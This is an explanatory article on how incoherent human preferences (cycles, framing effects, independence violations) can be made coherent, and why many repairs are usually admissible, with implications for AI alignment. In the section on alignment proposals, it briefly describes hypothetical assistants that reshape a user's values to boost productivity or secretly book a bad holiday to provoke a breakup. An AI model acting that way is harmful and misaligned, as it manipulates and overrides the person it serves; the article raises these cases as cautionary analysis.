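# Non-uniqueness in making incoherent human preferences coherent

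## What are coherent preferences, and why would an AI repair incoherent ones?

A person has a preference when they rank one thing above another, such as tea above coffee. Economists and philosophers call a person's preferences coherent when, taken together, they satisfy certain consistency rules. Real preferences often break those rules. Someone may prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. Their preferences may also change with the wording of a question or conflict with what they conclude on reflection. Some artificial intelligence researchers want AI systems to serve what people would want after careful thought, and such a system must decide what to do when a person's wishes contradict each other. A repair is any change that makes incoherent preferences coherent. Most incoherent preferences allow several repairs, which differ in the wishes they keep.

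### The consistency rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines the basic terms using one comparison, "at least as good as". A preference relation on a fixed set of options consists of every pair in which the person finds the first option at least as good as the second. She strictly prefers tea to coffee if she finds tea at least as good as coffee but not coffee at least as good as tea. She is indifferent between two options if she finds each at least as good as the other, as she probably does with two identical cartons of milk.

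Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Someone violates completeness if, for example, they cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda would be worse, but do not think the two are equally bad either. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists require only that a person be able to fill the gaps in their preferences without breaking the other rules.

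Coherence rules such as transitivity constrain sets of preferences. Transitivity requires that someone who likes cherries more than blueberries and blueberries more than strawberries also likes cherries more than strawberries. The textbook chapter *Rationality, preferences and utility theory*, which uses this example, adds that a preference for blueberries over strawberries is not, by itself, open to rational criticism.

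Transitivity is easy to break. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she cannot taste a difference, she prefers less sugar, to limit her intake. But she can tell one lump from three, and she has a sweet tooth. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A in this way is called a cycle.

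Independence is a condition on preferences involving risk. Roughly, if a person prefers one prospect to another, she should still prefer it when the same chance of a third thing is mixed into both. For example, a person who would rather holiday by the sea than in the mountains should also prefer a raffle ticket for the seaside trip to a ticket with the same odds for the mountain one. Gustafsson gives an example of someone who violates independence. She prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because she does not want to risk getting nothing. But she also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because now she risks getting nothing either way. The second pair of gambles is the same as the first, except that she must first win a draw with a two-in-three chance of success, so independence requires her to have the same preference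 in both.

A utility function assigns each option a number, so that the person prefers whichever option has the higher number and is indifferent between options with equal numbers. For breakfast drinks, coffee, tea and juice could be assigned 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and 0, since only the order matters. Complete and transitive preferences over a finite list of options always have such a function. The coffee drinker's preferences have none, because it would need u(one lump) > u(two) > u(three) > u(one lump). The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if preferences over gambles also satisfy independence and a technical condition called continuity, the numbers can be chosen so that a gamble's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The choices about the millions have no utility function of this kind. With the utility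 of getting nothing set at 0, the first choice requires u($1M) > ½ u($3M). The second requires ⅓ u($3M) > ⅔ u($1M), which is the same as ½ u($3M) > u($1M) and so contradicts the first.

Coherent preferences, then, are usually complete and transitive ones, with independence added where risk is involved.

### The money pump

The standard argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump, whose basic idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. Gustafsson's version is set in a dean's office in 1955. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the more prestigious post pays only $500 less. But she prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 matters more to her than the difference in prestige.

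She pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

The argument assumes, as the Stanford entry on preferences points out, that the person can trade the items together with money and that, whatever she has already paid, there is always some fee at which the next swap still looks worthwhile. A more obvious objection is that a candidate who foresaw the whole sequence would stop partway. Gustafsson agrees that she would take C and refuse the next offer, so he rearranges the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to let her keep contract A and make no further offers. If she declines, he will offer her B in exchange for A, free of charge, and if she declines that too, he will offer her C in exchange for A, also free. She reasons backwards. At the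 last offer she would take C over A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less $20, and she prefers A even at that price. So she pays $20 to keep A, though she could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

A candidate who resolved at the start to refuse everything, and stuck to it, would escape the pump. Gustafsson argues that such resoluteness has problems of its own, and the dispute continues. But even if the money-pump argument succeeds, the $60 loss gives the candidate a reason to change some preference without giving her a reason to change one rather than another. Each of her choices made sense given her preferences. Gustafsson's target is the structure of those preferences, and the requirement he defends rules out only their combination. She could therefore stop the pump by dropping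 any one of her three preferences (A to B, B to C, or C to A).

Even an instruction that names the preference to be changed can leave more than one possible result. The Stanford entry gives the example of a shopper who ranks three brands of mustard A, B, C and then comes to like C better than A. The orders C, A, B and C, B, A both fit her new taste. Requiring that only C move would select the first, but that is a further instruction that isn't part of her change of taste.

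### Why an AI would need a ranking

Much of machine learning involves building systems that raise a score. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe how this approach shaped work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Some methods infer a person's goals from her behaviour, while others train a model on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Both kinds assume that a reward or utility function represents what people prefer, and the system then maximizes that function. No such function can represent a cycle of preferences. A cycle also leaves the system without a best option to pursue, since the person prefers another option to each of the three. If the system is to optimize anyway, its designers or their training method must supply a ranking that the person doesn't have.

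Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the assumption is a mistake. In their view, rational agents need not have globally coherent preferences, and it is unclear what it means to align an AI with even one person whose preferences conflict across contexts.

Another reason for repair has more to do with the person's own good. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, an essay on procedures for making preferences consistent, describes an AI assistant to a gambling addict who has a cyclic preference that predictably costs him money at the casino, although he otherwise cares about money. An assistant that acted on this preference would help him lose money. The essay allows from the start that a procedure may return several consistent rankings for one inconsistent input.

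The best-known proposal to have an AI serve idealized wishes is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) intended as the goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He uses "volition" to mean what a person would choose with better understanding, which may differ from what she decides now. The AI would start from knowledge of people's minds and work out what they would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. The proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but the extrapolation begins with individuals, and Yudkowsky says that any given human is "inconsistent under reflection". He later explained, in a remark quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, that an extrapolated volition need not be coherent and that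 the AI should act only on the parts that are.

### False beliefs and conflicting wishes

Yudkowsky introduces volition with an easy case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has not really helped him. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives a more everyday example in which a friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator holds only lemonade, and you bring the lemonade. In both cases the helper is justified in departing from the request. Anyone can check what is in the boxes, and the contents do not depend on Fred's values, so correcting his request does not bring in anyone else's values.

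Yudkowsky uses "muddle" to mean self-contradiction. In his example, you would not want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but if you did not get one, you would complain that you wanted it. This can happen even if you have every fact about bananas right, so a helper who treats either the complaint or the refusal as your real wish needs a reason other than correcting a factual mistake.

Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume explain the difference by saying that people should adjust their beliefs to fit the world, but try to make the world fit their desires. On this view, beliefs can be judged by a standard outside the person's values, but desires can't. Humeans can still criticize preferences for conflicting with one another, but the conflict doesn't show which preference should change. Their opponents hold that some or all preferences are a kind of belief. If that were right, there might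 also be a correct way to resolve inconsistencies among them.

In practice the two operations can be hard to tell apart. A job candidate's cycle might rest on a mistake about the teaching load in one of the contracts, and disappear when she reads it. And sometimes a person's own outlook can settle a conflict that no fact about the world could. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a hope that would grow stronger as he got older. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. Fred's own wish to be rid of the hatred settles the conflict. Such a wish is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences.

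Many conflicts come without such a guide. Arbital considers a diner who would pick onions over pineapple on her pizza, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. It suggests that a helper could give her whatever she picks when all three are on offer, measure which topping she would enjoy most, or let her choose and only make sure that the pizza is not poisonous. The helper could also work out what she would ask for after learning that her preferences are circular, and fall back on one of the other methods if her answer varied wildly with the explanation. Arbital offers the list as reassurance that incoherence is no excuse for refusing to help, which seems reasonable for pizza. But the methods may select different toppings, because measuring enjoyment prioritizes her pleasure while asking her after the explanation prioritizes her considered judgment. Arbital touches on the underlying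 difficulty when it notes that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others.

### How alignment proposals already handle inner conflict

*The self-unalignment problem*, an essay for alignment researchers, argues that existing proposals already contain answers to this question, most of them implicit. It treats alignment as a relation between an AI and a person, and asks whether the person is aligned with herself. It models her as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a mechanism that turns what the parts want into action. "What she wants" could then mean either the mechanism's output or what the parts want.

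An AI that acts on a person's requests as stated neglects whatever the mechanism producing those requests underweights. It may also learn to change how much the person cares about different things. Suppose you ask an assistant to make you more productive at work. Making you stop caring about friends, family, sport and art would serve the request, at least for a while, because they all take up your attention.

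An AI that works from the parts of a person's preferences replaces her own way of weighing them with a better-resourced one, and may override what she decided. In the essay's example, someone asks for a nice holiday destination for herself and her partner. The AI simulates years of her inner deliberation, concludes that she really wants to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel.

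The third approach is to train a large model to represent the whole person, including her conflicts, and then scale everything up. The outcome may depend on which of her values happened to be easy to represent. According to the essay, appealing to meta-preferences does not obviously help, because they can also conflict, and there may be many stable combinations of preferences and meta-preferences. Fred was lucky to have a meta-preference that pointed clearly in one direction. The essay describes coherent extrapolated volition as aimed at the right problem but far from anything an engineer could turn into a training objective.

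These cases are invented, and the claim that all existing proposals fall short is, in the essay's words, an "impression". The point about silence is harder to dismiss, because a system that acts for someone with conflicting wishes will resolve the conflict somehow, even if nobody chose the method.

Whether a repair can be neutral therefore depends on how many repairs are admissible. A repair is admissible if it fits the consistency rules and everything there is to know about the person, meaning her choices, her considered judgments, and her wishes about her own wishes. Someone who never accepted completeness may object to the rules as well. If only one repair is admissible, the person's own outlook determines it, and two competent repairers working separately would return the same ranking. If there are several, the repairer determines the result, because whatever selects among them, such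 as a measure of distance or a programmer's default, did not come from her.

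## When do two choices really contradict each other?

Two choices that look contradictory may be consistent, and counting the admissible repairs makes sense only if there is a contradiction to repair. Suppose a person always takes x when she can have x or y, but takes y when she can have x, y or z. In *When x Becomes x′*, Hudík observes that this conflicts with maximizing only if x and y are the same things in both situations, and that choice theorists have mostly relied on intuition to decide whether they are.

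### The last apple on the tray

Economists call the rule against this kind of reversal Chernoff's condition. If someone picks x over y, then adding options should not lead her to pick y while x is still available. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, discuss several people who break the rule without seeming irrational. A party guest takes a pear from a tray of several pears and one apple. If there had been a second apple, he would have taken an apple, because he thinks it rude to take the last fruit of its kind. A woman agrees to have coffee with a man she met a few hours ago rather than go home. When he mentions that they could also smoke marijuana, she goes home. A diner who can have steak or fish orders fish, then switches to steak when the waiter tells him that the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails. He wants neither, but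 in his experience only good restaurants serve them, and only good restaurants cook steak well.

The guest cares about the tray as a whole, since whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is on the tray. The woman cares about what the man is like, and the diner cares about how good the steak will be. These things don't depend on the menu, but the longer menu gives information about them.

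The fruit tray and the coffee invitation come from the economist Amartya Sen. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing something external to them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

An obvious reply is that the examples are badly described. In *Choosing and Describing*, Neumann (2007) considers someone who always takes the second-largest piece of cake. He takes the smaller of two pieces, but when a still larger third piece is added, he takes the one he passed over before. If the descriptions include each piece's rank by size, he chooses the second-largest piece every time. Neumann thinks all of Sen's inconsistencies disappear this way.

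Bhattacharyya and colleagues generalize this reply. They treat "an apple from this tray" and "an apple from that tray" as one option unless the trays differ in some feature that the guest's norms refer to. With the options redrawn this way, his choices satisfy Chernoff's condition. But they think the exercise supports Sen, because an observer who had never heard of the norm would not know which apples to treat as different options. When someone appears to violate the condition, the observer can conclude only that she is inconsistent or that the description omits something she cares about. Since a person may care about indefinitely many things, observing more of her choices never rules out the second possibility.

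To be safe, an observer could write the whole menu into every option, so that the guest chooses between things like "an apple from a tray with one apple and ten pears". But then no option appears on more than one menu, and, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out, it becomes logically impossible to break the rule, whatever the guest chooses.

### Maurice stays at home

John Broome raised the same difficulty for transitivity in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using an example that Filipović (2024) works through in detail in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he doesn't like to be a coward and staying at home would be cowardly when he could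 have gone to the mountains. Choosing Rome over the mountains doesn't bother him, because he sees that choice as cultured.

Writing ≻ for "is preferred to", his preferences are

home ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home,

which is a cycle. Now treat staying at home after refusing the mountains as a different outcome from staying at home when the mountains never came up. His preferences become

home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home with cowardice,

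and the cycle has gone.

This matters in practice to anyone who has to act for Maurice. Suppose a travel agent can arrange any of the three options. If staying at home counts as one outcome, Maurice's preferences form a cycle, and the agent has to override one of them to get a best option. If it counts as two, then staying at home with the mountains on offer is the cowardly kind, which comes last, and the agent should book Rome without overriding any of his preferences.

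But the same device removes every cycle. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, whose only objective is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of peculiar feelings about how the companies are paired. He can treat "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes, rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, and claim that his preferences are transitive. Anyone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can split A in the same way. If people may split outcomes however they like, transitivity rules out no preferences, and neither does the view that rationality consists only in consistency.

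Broome concluded that some distinctions have to be ruled out. On his principle, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. In a second version, which he regards as essentially the same condition, people may split outcomes as finely as they like but must be indifferent between outcomes if no justifier separates them. Maurice has a justifier if refusing the mountains to stay at home really is cowardly, because cowardice makes staying at home worse. But a list of justifiers does more than require consistency. Telling Herb that he may not prefer one Fiat share to the other means criticizing a single preference on its own, which followers of Hume say nobody can do.

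Filipović objects that Broome's test is hard to apply without already knowing the answer. Suppose instead that if Maurice stays at home, he will watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after turning down a trip to real ones. Whether this makes staying at home a different outcome depends on whether feeling silly makes it worse in the relevant sense. That seems to depend on whether it is reasonable for Maurice to distinguish the two outcomes on these grounds, which the test was meant to establish.

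Other philosophers have tried to avoid Broome's list. James Dreier would ask Maurice about comparisons he could never face, such as staying at home without cowardice against going mountaineering. Maurice would count as transitive if and only if his answers fit the four-place ranking above. Herb could pass this test too, since he may well prefer Fiat-next-to-Renault to Volkswagen. Mamou, whom Filipović also discusses, would start from a description that contains everything relevant to the person and then check for transitivity. But the pairing of Fiat with Volkswagen is relevant to Herb, so the description would have to include it.

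Filipović concludes from these failures that if a person's own concerns decide which outcomes differ, hardly any preferences are contradictory, and if something else decides, it has to come from a theory of what people may reasonably care about. He would rather give up splitting outcomes so finely and accept that transitivity applies only in some domains, although someone then has to say which ones. He may be too pessimistic about Herb. Herb says he wants only a higher return, and the company listed next to Fiat has no effect on Fiat's return, so his own aim counts against treating Fiat as a different outcome when it is listed next to a different company. Herb would be harder to answer if he insisted that he cared about the pairing for its own sake.

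### The disease problem

In Maurice's case, the other options available changed what a choice meant. In other cases, the options stay the same and only the wording changes. A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented that affects what people choose but presumably should not.

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this gain frame, 72 percent chose the certain programme. A second group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the gamble offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In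 this loss frame, 22 percent chose the certain programme. The programmes are the same in both versions, because if 200 of the 600 live, the other 400 die.

The psychologists explain the difference by saying that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and take it when choosing between losses. People who read "saved" compare the outcomes with 600 deaths and see gains, while people who read "die" compare them with no deaths and see losses.

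Each of these students saw only one version, so the percentages do not show that any individual contradicted himself. But Kahneman and Tversky (1984) report in *Choices, Values, and Frames* that the effect persists when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. People who see their conflicting answers are typically puzzled. After rereading both versions, they still want the certain programme in one and the gamble in the other, but they also want to give the same answer to both.

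Someone acting for such a person could follow the answer given in the gain frame and choose the certain programme, or follow the answer given in the loss frame and gamble. They could also ask the question again in a third wording, or leave both answers as they are.

Trusting one frame requires a reason to think that its reference point is the right one. Some framing conflicts provide a reason. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 73 percent of 150 people made a pair of choices that together gave them a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The pair they rejected would have given them the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When another 86 people saw the combined amounts, all of them chose the better pair. In that case, it is clear which answer to drop, even without a theory of values. For the disease problem,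 however, Tversky and Kahneman say "it is not obvious which preferences should be abandoned." They compare frames to viewpoints in a mountain range, from which the relative heights of the peaks seem to change. Peaks have true heights, so a hiker knows that some of those impressions are wrong, but preferences have no such objective standard.

Someone would also have to choose the third wording. Kahneman and Tversky ask whether people should think about a health policy in terms of overall mortality, deaths from disease, or deaths from this particular disease, and they don't say which. One could also compare the average number of deaths, which is 400 for both programmes, so they tie. This guarantees the same answer in every frame, but only by ignoring any concern the person has about risk.

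Tversky and Kahneman suggest a different way to choose a frame, by asking "What will I feel then?" and using the one that best predicts the experience. But they note that a frame can also change the experience itself, as when a loss hurts less because someone thinks of it as the cost of a benefit. In such cases, they write, adopting a frame is "an ethically significant act".

It would be easy to defend letting both answers stand if "200 saved" and "400 dead" were different outcomes, like Maurice's two ways of staying at home. Broome's test counts them as different only if they differ in something that justifies a preference, and it is hard to see what that could be when the same people live and die. If they are the same outcome and both answers stand, whoever words the question decides which programme goes ahead.

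### Schelling's tax example

For the disease, one can at least write a sentence that gives both numbers. Even this does not help in a case the economist Thomas Schelling described in *Choice and Consequence* (1984). He asked his students whether the tax exemption for children should be larger for rich families than for poor ones, and they found this unacceptable. He then pointed out that the exemption treats the childless household as the norm, and that the law could instead treat a family with children as the norm and charge childless households a surcharge. The students also rejected the idea that poor childless households should pay as large a surcharge as rich ones.

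Let D be the extra tax a childless household pays compared with a family with children on the same income. The exemption and the surcharge are both names for D. The students' first answer requires D to be no larger for the rich than for the poor, but their second requires it to be larger for the rich, so no tax schedule can satisfy both.

A legislator could avoid both words by drawing up a table of what each kind of household owes. But the students' intuitions were about helping families and penalizing the childless, and these don't determine what numbers to put in the table. There is no obvious neutral wording that would show what the students really wanted.

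### When a frame gives a reason

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that the wording of a choice often carries information, because speakers do not choose their words at random. In one of their experiments, people began with a full cup and an empty cup and poured half the water from one into the other. When asked for the half-empty cup, they tended to hand over the one that had started full. "Half empty" and "half full" describe the same amount of water, but a listener can learn something from which phrase the speaker used, which Sher and McKenzie call information leakage. Similarly, a patient who hears a surgeon talk about survival rates rather than death rates might reasonably infer that the surgeon thinks well of the operation, just as the diner learned about the steak from the frog's legs.

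If leakage explains a person's shifting answers, a helper can treat them much like Fred's mistake about the boxes, by finding out what she inferred from the wording and telling her whether it is true. But leakage is a less convincing explanation for the people who kept both answers after reading both versions of the disease problem, since by then they had whatever information either wording carried.

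In *Frame It Again* (2020), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes the bolder claim that a person can reasonably value one thing differently under two descriptions while knowing that both describe the same thing. His example is Agamemnon, whose fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez argues that each description brings out considerations relevant to the decision, and that someone who could see the sacrifice in only one way would understand it less well.

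This seems right about Agamemnon, and perhaps about Schelling's students, who had reasons for both of their answers. It is less plausible for every framing effect. Tversky and Kahneman mention that the credit-card industry wanted shops to call the difference between card and cash prices a cash discount rather than a credit-card surcharge, because customers mind losing a discount less than paying a surcharge. Neither label seems to bring out a consideration about the purchase that the other hides. Even where both frames give real reasons, Agamemnon must still either sail or stay. Bermúdez's argument gives grounds for not repairing Agamemnon's preferences by deleting one description, but it doesn't settle how much weight each reason should have.

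### People who choose alike in both frames

Economists who discount frames rely on their own values about what should count, and some ignore any choice that changes with the frame. Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck ask in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020) how much economists can learn from people whose choices don't change.

The disease problem illustrates their method. Assume that the two groups of students were alike, that the wording doesn't affect what anyone really wants, and that it pushes people in only one direction, so that nobody gambles in the gain frame but plays safe in the loss frame. Then the 22 percent who chose the certain programme in the loss frame would also have chosen it in the gain frame, and the 28 percent who gambled in the gain frame would also have gambled in the loss frame. The remaining 50 percent would switch. If people who make the same choice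 in both frames are choosing what they prefer, then 22 out of every 50 of them, or 44 percent, prefer the certain programme. Without the assumption that the wording pushes in only one direction, 44 percent is an upper limit.

We cannot tell from these choices what the switchers prefer. The share of all students who prefer the certain programme could be anywhere from 22 percent, if every switcher really prefers the gamble, to 72 percent, if none does. To narrow the range, Goldin and Reck need an assumption about how preferences are related to sensitivity to the frame. The simplest is that they are unrelated, which would put the share at 44 percent of all students. A weaker version assumes this only among people who share observable traits such as age or income. Goldin and Reck apply their tools to pension plans, where enrolling workers automatically changes how many take part. Workers who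 stay with the default may well have different savings needs from those who make an active choice, in which case the simplest assumption fails. The result is also a proportion, so a policymaker can use it as an estimate for a population, but an assistant serving one switcher learns from it mainly what other people prefer.

Even steady choices may not reveal a person's preferences. Rubinstein and Salant (2009), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioral Datasets*, assume that a person has a true ranking and that some mental process distorts it, so what an observer should infer depends on the process. Suppose a voter ranks three parties Left, Centre, Right on one occasion and Centre, Right, Left on another. If her mistakes only swap parties that are next to each other in her true ranking, that ranking must be Centre, Left, Right, even though she never reported it.

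A person can rank b above a in two different circumstances and still prefer a. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, a person ranks four things (c, b, a, d) in one circumstance and (d, b, a, c) in another. Suppose that whenever she mistakenly reverses two things that are far apart in her true ranking, she also reverses everything between them. Then her true ranking can't be (c, b, a, d), because her second answer would have reversed c and d while leaving b above a. Rubinstein and Salant show that only two true rankings fit both answers, (c, a, b, d) and (d, a, b, c), and she prefers a to b in both.

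## In how many ways can a preference cycle be broken?

A person's choices can form a cycle even when the options and their wording stay the same. Suppose an assistant helps a woman choose among three ways to spend her free evenings, A, B and C. Over several months it offers her each pair 20 times. She picks A over B 15 times (75 percent), B over C 13 times (65 percent), and C over A 12 times (60 percent). If she prefers whichever option in a pair she picks more than half the time, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

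Three options can be ranked in six ways, and no ranking matches all three of her preferences. The assistant can compare the rankings by how many of her preferences each one reverses or by how many of her 60 choices each one contradicts.

| Order, best first | Preferences reversed | Choices contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 24 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 26 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 30 |
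| B, A, C | 2 | 34 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 36 |

### Cutting the fewest links

If only the number of reversed preferences matters, the rankings ABC, CAB and BCA tie, because each reverses one preference. Computer scientists draw such preferences as a network, with a link from each preferred option to the one it beats. A minimum feedback arc set is a smallest set of links whose removal leaves no cycle. In the woman's network, any one of the three links is such a set. If the assistant removes the link from C to A, the remaining links put A above B and B above C. Transitivity then requires A above C, which reverses the deleted preference.

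For a longer list, the assistant similarly finds a smallest set of links to cut, arranges the options so that every remaining link points down the list, and fills in any missing comparisons. In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, the pseudonymous researcher niplav proves that this yields exactly the orders that differ from the original preferences by the fewest changes, counting each added or removed link as one change. When a person strictly prefers one option in every pair, mathematicians call these Slater orders.

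The woman's percentages can break the tie. Kemeny's rule, proposed for combining the rankings of several voters, selects the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments. If each of her 60 choices counts as a vote, the rule selects A, B, C, with 24 contradictions. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) shows that this is again a feedback arc set problem, except that each link now has a weight equal to its margin of victory. Her margins are 10, 6 and 4 choices, so the link to cut is C over A, which has the smallest margin.

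If she had picked C over A once more, the rankings A, B, C and C, A, B would have tied, each contradicting 25 choices. The rule also assumes that a preference matters less if she acts on it less consistently. She may care a great deal about C on the evenings when she picks it over A, and weighting the links by their importance to her could lead to cutting a different link.

Finding a Slater or Kemeny order is also NP-hard, so every known method that always finds one can become extremely slow as the list grows. This isn't a problem with three evenings, but an assistant ranking hundreds of options might have to accept an order that is only close to minimal. The approximate method it used would then influence which order she gets.

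### Fitting scores instead

Jiang and colleagues propose a faster method, HodgeRank, which gives each option a score. It starts from margins, meaning the share of choices an option wins minus the share it loses. The woman's margins are +0.50 for A over B, +0.30 for B over C, and +0.20 for C over A. HodgeRank looks for the scores whose differences come closest to these margins, by minimizing

(s_A − s_B − 0.50)² + (s_B − s_C − 0.30)² + (s_C − s_A − 0.20)².

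No scores fit perfectly, because the three differences always add up to zero and the three margins add up to 1. When a person has compared every pair equally often, the best score for each option is the sum of its margins divided by the number of options:

- A: (0.50 − 0.20) / 3 = +0.10
- B: (0.30 − 0.50) / 3 ≈ −0.07
- C: (0.20 − 0.30) / 3 ≈ −0.03

The order is therefore A, C, B. HodgeRank here gives the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method, which in this case ranks the options by their overall win rates (57.5 percent for A, 47.5 percent for C and 45 percent for B).

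This order reverses two of her three preferences and contradicts half of her choices. She picked B over C 65 percent of the time, but C ranks above B because B lost heavily to A while C beat A. One could defend this by arguing that her choices involving A are also evidence about how much she likes B and C. One could also object that she has compared B and C directly, 20 times, and that A is irrelevant to that comparison. If A were no longer available, HodgeRank would put B above C. The Kemeny order, A, B, C, has a similar problem. It puts A above C, but if B were removed, her 60 percent preference for C over A would put C first.

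Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Saari and Merlin on how far the Kemeny and Borda orders can differ. Kemeny's first-placed option always ranks above Kemeny's last-placed option in the Borda order, and the same holds with the methods exchanged. Otherwise, the two orders can differ in any way.

HodgeRank improves on a bare ranking by also measuring how much of the data the ranking leaves out. It splits the margins into a consistent part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they cannot. The woman's scores imply margins of +0.17 for A over B, −0.03 for B over C, and −0.13 for C over A. Subtracting these from the actual margins leaves +0.33 on each of the three links. This remainder gives no reason to put any option first, because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A by the same amount.

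Jiang and colleagues measure the size of the cyclic part by dividing its sum of squares by that of the original margins. For the woman this is 0.33 / 0.38, or 88 percent. When they ranked six films using Netflix ratings, they got 30 percent with their best way of computing the margins. They also check each pair separately, and distrust its order if the cyclic part is larger than the difference in scores. Among the films, the order of *Witness* and *October Sky* failed this test, because the cyclic part was 3.6 times the difference in one cycle and 4.1 times in another. For the woman, the cyclic part is 2 times the difference for A and B, 2.5 times for A and C, and 10 times for B and C, so every pair fails. When the cyclic part is this large, Jiang and colleagues see no reason to treat the ranking as more informative than the cycle.

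On a longer list, the cycles may be confined to small groups of options. Jiang and colleagues imagine a crowd of gourmets who cannot agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. niplav proves that if the options split into two groups, and a person prefers everything in one to everything in the other, every minimal repair made by cutting links keeps the preferred group on top. An assistant that only has to choose between the groups can leave the cycles within them unresolved.

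If the assistant ignores the percentages and gives every link the same margin, HodgeRank scores A, B and C equally. Treating the cycle as a tie favours no option, but it doesn't produce an order. It also describes the woman as indifferent between A and B, although she picks A three times out of four. If the assistant still has to book something, it could pick one of the three at random, with odds that reflect her margins.

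### How the number of repairs grows

With more options, most sets of preferences have several minimal repairs. niplav computed the minimal repairs for every possible set of preferences over five options, allowing a person to prefer either option in a pair, be indifferent, or have no ranking. There are 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 such sets, counting links from an option to itself, which do not affect the proportions. Only 9.9 percent have a unique minimal repair, and the average number of minimal repairs is 9.4. In a random sample of 1,580 sets of preferences over seven options, 3.6 percent had a unique minimal repair and the average was 36.4. Seven options can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so the preferences typically rule out more than 99 percent of the orders but still leave dozens.

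niplav conjectures that the average grows without limit, but has not proved it. The averages also treat every set of preferences as equally likely. Real people's preferences are not random, so the 9.9 percent does not estimate how many people have a unique repair.

Cycles cause only some of the non-uniqueness. With three options there are 512 possible sets of preferences, and 368 of them have more than one minimal repair. Of those 368, 16 are cycles like the woman's. In the other 352, the person is indifferent between at least two options or has not ranked them, and the repair has to put one above the other. Someone who prefers a to b and has no view about c has three minimal repairs, because c can go at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. For someone with no preferences at all, all six orders are minimal repairs.

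An earlier draft by niplav, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, gives an example with both a cycle and missing comparisons. A person's preferences form a cycle in which she ranks b above c, c above e, e above f, f above g, and g above b. She also prefers a to b and c to d, and has not compared the other 14 pairs. The cycle can be cut in five places, and each cut leaves between 4 and 29 ways to rank all seven options, for a total of 49 minimal repairs. Someone who did not regard the missing comparisons as mistakes would only cut the cycle, which leaves five repairs. niplav asks whether adding a preference is a bigger change than removing one, but does not settle the question. The distance measure counts them equally.

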